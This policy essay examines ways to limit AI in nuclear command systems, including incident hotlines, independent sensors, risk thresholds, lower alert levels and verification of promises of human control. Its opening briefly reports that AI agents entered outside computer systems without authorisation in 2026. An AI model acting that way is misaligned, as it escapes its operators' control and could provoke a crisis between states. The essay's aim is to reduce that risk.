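AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation in 2026, so governments have good reason to prepare for an intrusion that nobody ordered. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline between the United States and China for such incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before either understands what happened. Either country could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Su and colleagues suggest that India and Pakistan could also benefit from one.

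A hotline is meant to correct a false belief about intent. Each side can see whether the other answers, so compliance is easier to check than it is for any rule about software. But an answer does not prove that the message is true, since a deliberate attacker could also claim that its attack was an accident.

The caller could make an honest claim more believable by including information that an attacker would want to keep secret, such as how to recognise other copies of the agent, which networks it could have entered, and the command that shuts it down. The caller would lose a cyber tool by sharing this information, but a real attacker would have more to lose because the recipient could use it to stop the attack.

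The existing hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own.

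The two governments could allow for this by agreeing in peacetime on a few standard messages that duty officers could send without asking anyone. The most useful might confirm that the other side had received the warning and was investigating. The incident channel that followed the September summit could carry such messages. It is doubtful that Beijing would delegate even this much authority, but its officers would only have to acknowledge a call, not explain Chinese policy.

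Even a prompt answer on a hotline may come too late for programs that react in seconds. A hotline would work better alongside a rule that defensive software may automatically block, disconnect and repair anything inside its owner's networks, but needs a person's approval to act inside anyone else's. States would counter-attack somewhat more slowly, but their automatic defences would be less likely to look like the start of a war.

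### Independent sensors and a human assessment

Another limit would prevent software from recommending a launch until two different kinds of sensor had separately reported an attack and an officer had assessed the reports. Saltini and Pan's safeguards against a false alarm include backup systems and operators who check the original sensor data. The American rule of two sources already meets part of this limit. Requiring such confirmation reduces a fear both sides share, that either will launch because of a mistake.

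Two sensors are no longer enough if one AI model interprets both. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* repeats Shanahan's warning that software that merges many sources into a single picture can create false confidence. A sound rule would therefore require a separate program for each sensor, preferably built by different teams using different training data. It would also let the officer see each sensor's readings before the merged picture.

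Satellites can photograph large warning radars, but outsiders cannot tell whether the radars and warning satellites feed one program or two. Su and colleagues report that analysts think China combines data from its warning sensors at joint command posts. Even if so, that doesn't show whether Chinese officers keep the sources apart when they judge an alarm.

The rule also makes a real attack more likely to go unconfirmed. If each kind of sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, both will detect about 98 per cent of them. If damage in a conventional war reduces each sensor to 80 per cent, both will detect only 64 per cent. A state that depends on launch on warning would then be tempted to drop the requirement, at a time when a false alarm would also be most dangerous. If a state can retaliate after an attack has landed, it can accept the lower detection rate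 and keep the requirement.

Smaller nuclear powers may not have two kinds of long-range sensor. India has reportedly been negotiating to buy advanced warning radars from Russia. By one official's account, Pakistan had less than a minute to judge an incoming Indian missile in 2025, which is too little time for a careful assessment with any number of sensors. For such neighbours, limits on where each side bases or fires its missiles could help more than a rule about software.

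No inspector could confirm compliance, but a state that broke this rule would mostly endanger itself. The rule is more likely to fail through haste, budget cuts or a contractor's enthusiasm for a single integrated system than through deliberate cheating.

### Test standards and published doctrine

Saltini and Pan think that promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security, because they don't indicate how likely an accident is. They propose that states agree on a numerical limit instead, such as an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could then decide how to meet it.

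The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once mostly told companies which safety equipment to install. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they moved towards setting results that companies had to achieve. By 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates the approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip-cord or an automatic device.

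Engineers estimate the risk by drawing an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens as each safeguard succeeds or fails. The table applies this method, with hypothetical figures, to a program that falsely reports an attack.

| Step | Officer checks the sensor data | Officer sees only the program's display |
|---|---|---|
| Program reports a false attack | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
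| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officer passes it on | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Accidental launches** | **1 in 100 million a year** | **1 in 2 million a year** |

The arrangement in which the officer checks the data stays below the threshold, while the other exceeds it five times over. Both have a human in the loop, so the usual promises don't distinguish between them. Saltini and Pan's approach does, which is the best argument for it. The threshold also applies to all faults together, so ten equally likely ways of raising a false alarm would reach it even in the safer arrangement.

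Nobody knows the real figures. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational mistakes poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. Shanahan notes that no current model or simulation can capture the entire nuclear command system in a real crisis. Operating experience is not enough either, because a state would need about 30 million years without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million a year. Any estimate therefore has to multiply guesses about how likely each safeguard is to fail, and it will be far too low if one cause can defeat several of them at once.

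Saltini and Pan also object that fixed rules about AI would be exceedingly difficult to verify. Their threshold has the same problem, because a government could announce that it had met the threshold and its rivals could not examine the calculation. The threshold would probably be more useful inside a government, where a safety office could use it to reject a risky system, than in an agreement between governments.

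Su and colleagues suggest standards that would be easier to adopt. Governments could apply stricter tests to AI that might enter nuclear systems, as the European Union's AI Act imposes heavier duties on riskier civilian uses. They could require a way to shut the software down. They could also include AI in safety reviews of their nuclear systems, such as the one the United States conducted in 2022. Rivals could compare their testing methods without revealing the results, much like the American disclosure about weapon locks in the 1960s.

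Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check that they follow good practice. Su and colleagues similarly propose that each nuclear power publish its approach to AI, to address the fear that a rival has installed something reckless. Outsiders could compare the published policy with budgets, exercises and the accounts of retired officers, but they still could not see the software. As with inspectors, a rival would distrust auditors from the country being audited, and that country would not admit foreign ones.

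How much a published doctrine reveals will depend on its wording. A future whistleblower could more easily show that a state had broken a rule that "no program may send a launch order" than one that requires "appropriate human oversight." Tests could also encourage the adoption they are meant to restrain, if officials treat a system that has passed in peacetime as fit for a crisis.

### More time before a launch

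States could also reduce their need for fast software by planning for slower launches. Kimball recommends that they move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

Lower alert levels would reduce the fear that a rival will launch by mistake or strike without notice. How much outsiders could see depends on how a state lowers them. They could not see a decision to wait until enemy warheads have landed before retaliating, or a change of target settings like the one the United States and Russia promised in 1994. Rivals could check physical steps much more easily, such as storing warheads away from their missiles or placing heavy obstacles on silo doors. Inspectors could count the obstacles without learning how the weapons work.

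These measures are weakest when a crisis begins. Suppose two states store their warheads apart from their missiles, and each needs 24 hours to put them back. If one state starts this work and the other detects it by satellite six hours later and immediately does the same, the first will have armed missiles for six hours while its rival's still lack warheads. Each would be afraid of starting second, and preparations made out of caution would look just like preparations to attack. Storage sites might also be tempting targets, since an attacker could destroy the warheads for many missiles by hitting one bunker.

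Submarines at sea make this much less dangerous, because they can retaliate even if the other side gets ready first. The United States and Russia could therefore make their silo-based missiles slower to launch at less risk than a country that depends mainly on land-based weapons. Both would lose the option of launching those missiles before an attack destroyed them. How much that matters depends on how much each government trusts its submarines.

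Some nuclear states may now be raising their alert levels. American officials believe that China may be adopting launch on warning, and some analysts cited by Su and colleagues argue that India is acquiring the ability to do the same, even though it has supported lower alert levels at the UN. The analysts point to India's Agni missiles, which are kept in sealed canisters that allow crews to attach the warheads in advance. Even states that recommend lower alert levels are apparently reluctant to adopt them while they are unsure that their forces would survive an attack.

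### Promises that hold without an inspector

The formula for detection depends above all on what a state gains by cheating. If cheating gains it nothing or leaves it worse off, the state will keep the promise even if nobody could catch it. A ban on software with authority to launch comes closest to this case. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to machines, now or in the future. It argues that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines are more serious dangers because they could lead people to choose war.

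Such promises are easy to make, take effect at once and reveal no secrets, but they last only as long as the state sees its interests the same way. Suppose a state expects to lose 5 by automating, so it would keep its promise without inspection. A new missile then makes its leaders fear a decapitation strike, and they now expect to gain 10 by automating. If being caught would instead mean a loss of 10, the state's rival needs a better than even chance of catching it to deter automation, but has no inspectors in place. Inspection takes longer to arrange and is harder to accept, but it can still work after a state changes its mind.

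Automation may also make nuclear threats more credible, a use that the argument about self-interest overlooks. Schwartz and Horowitz presented more than 100 serving British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public with an imaginary Russian attack on Estonia, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons against NATO if it intervened. In one version people controlled the threatened strike, and in the other Russia had delegated it to an automated system. According to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of their work, automation made the public about 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons and the politicians about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence.

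The effect was moderate, and many participants did not change their position. Still, the result suggests that a government might benefit from threatening to let a machine decide. It could even claim to have an automatic system when it had none, since its rival's uncertainty might be enough to make the threat work.

A government that used automation to threaten an adversary could not keep it secret, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. A public promise of human control therefore has some value even if nobody can verify it, since the government would have to go back on it openly to make such a threat. The promise would offer no protection against a hidden system built purely for retaliation.

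### Which conditions AI meets

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and asked what distinguished the successes. States are more willing to give up a weapon if it has little military value or seems especially horrible. A limit is more likely to work if the rule is clear, if states can tell whether others are keeping it, and if only a few need to join.

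Military AI as a whole meets these conditions poorly because it is useful for almost everything, is spreading to many countries, and cannot be seen from outside. Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless think agreements on particular uses may be feasible. The idea of a machine starting a nuclear war comes closest to provoking the horror that helped stigmatise poison gas, while few people feel that way about a program that sorts radar signals. The next table applies some of the conditions to the proposals.

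| Limit | Military value a state gives up | Is the line clear? | Who has to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-launched attacks on NC3 | Some speed in cyber operations | Only if states agree what a person must approve | Every state with capable agents |
| AI-incident hotline | Almost none | Yes | Two rivals |
| Independent sensors and human assessment | Some speed, and some real warnings | Yes for sensors, less so for software | One state can start alone |
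| Test standards and doctrine | Some secrecy | Depends on the wording | One state can start alone |
| Lower alert levels | A chance to save silo-based missiles | Yes for physical steps | Usually both sides of a rivalry |

The hotline meets more of the conditions than the other limits do, though it would restrain states less. The agreements against accidental war show the same pattern, and it is no reason to reject the hotline. Stricter limits depend on agreement about what people must do, or on confidence that nuclear forces would survive an attack.

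Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could make AI limits easier to check by restricting a system's physical features or observable behaviour. Two of Su and colleagues' proposals fit this approach well. They propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems. They think no state operates such systems yet, though Russia's Poseidon torpedo worries them. The ban might also have to cover uncrewed craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise claim that their nuclear systems were conventional. Outsiders can often see that a vehicle has no crew, but not whether its warhead is nuclear.

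Su and colleagues also propose rules for how AI-enabled forces behave near each other, modelled on the Cold War agreements for ships and aircraft. Such rules could set safe distances for underwater drones that follow missile submarines. A submarine crew might detect a drone that came too close, whatever software it ran. But navies may not want to complain, because doing so would reveal where the submarine was and what it could hear.

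These measures matter only if governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that both sides must be open to a deal before discussing enforcement is useful, and doubts that rivals now are. Verification in turn affects political will, because a leader who expects the other side to cheat has little reason to negotiate.

### When a state suspects a breach

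A government that suspects cheating can err by ignoring it or by overreacting. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually ignores it. In its view, officials are so anxious to protect the arms control process that they avoid confronting violations and keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped.

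If that is how a government behaves, its rival loses nothing by being caught. In the formula, L falls to zero and the required chance of detection rises to 100 per cent, so no realistic inspection could deter cheating. The sceptics are right that a violation must have consequences, but that doesn't mean a state should act on every suspicion, especially when the suspicion concerns software it cannot see.

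Suppose a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. It then notices a suspicious sign, such as an exercise in which missile crews seem to play no part. Half of all cheating states would produce such a sign in a given year, but so would one in 20 honest states. The sign therefore raises the chance of cheating to 53 per cent. A second sign from a separate source, with the same error rates, would raise it to 92 per cent, so the state has good reason to look for one before making an accusation.

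Meanwhile, the state can ask its rival for an explanation in private, through a hotline or a regular meeting of officers. The request should be specific enough for a truthful answer to be useful. For example, the state could ask which steps in the exercise needed a person's approval. The request should also let the rival correct an honest mistake without public embarrassment. A refusal to answer is a reason for more caution, but as Iraq showed, it isn't conclusive.

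The state should also protect itself in ways that don't threaten the other side. It can disconnect exposed networks, move its leaders' communications to backup systems, and tell warning crews to expect false data. These precautions are useful whether or not the rival has cheated. Automating its own launch decisions would not be useful, since the reasons against it apply whatever the rival does.

If the evidence becomes strong, the response should match the agreement that the rival has broken. If the rival published a false account of its test methods, a state could stop sharing its own. If the rival secretly put its missiles on higher alert, the state could do the same and say publicly what would persuade it to lower the alert again. If an AI agent intrudes into a nuclear network, the state should respond faster, starting by establishing whether the agent's owner can and will stop it. Intruding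 into the rival's nuclear network in return would create the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

Publicly revealing evidence of a violation can backfire, according to work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that Coe and Vaynman cite. It may show the violator how the government obtained the evidence, which makes the next violation harder to detect. It may also weaken other states' reasons to comply, once they learn that somebody else is cheating. A government that learned about a rival's launch software from a spy might therefore have to confront the rival privately, or let a trusted ally confirm the claim without publishing the source.
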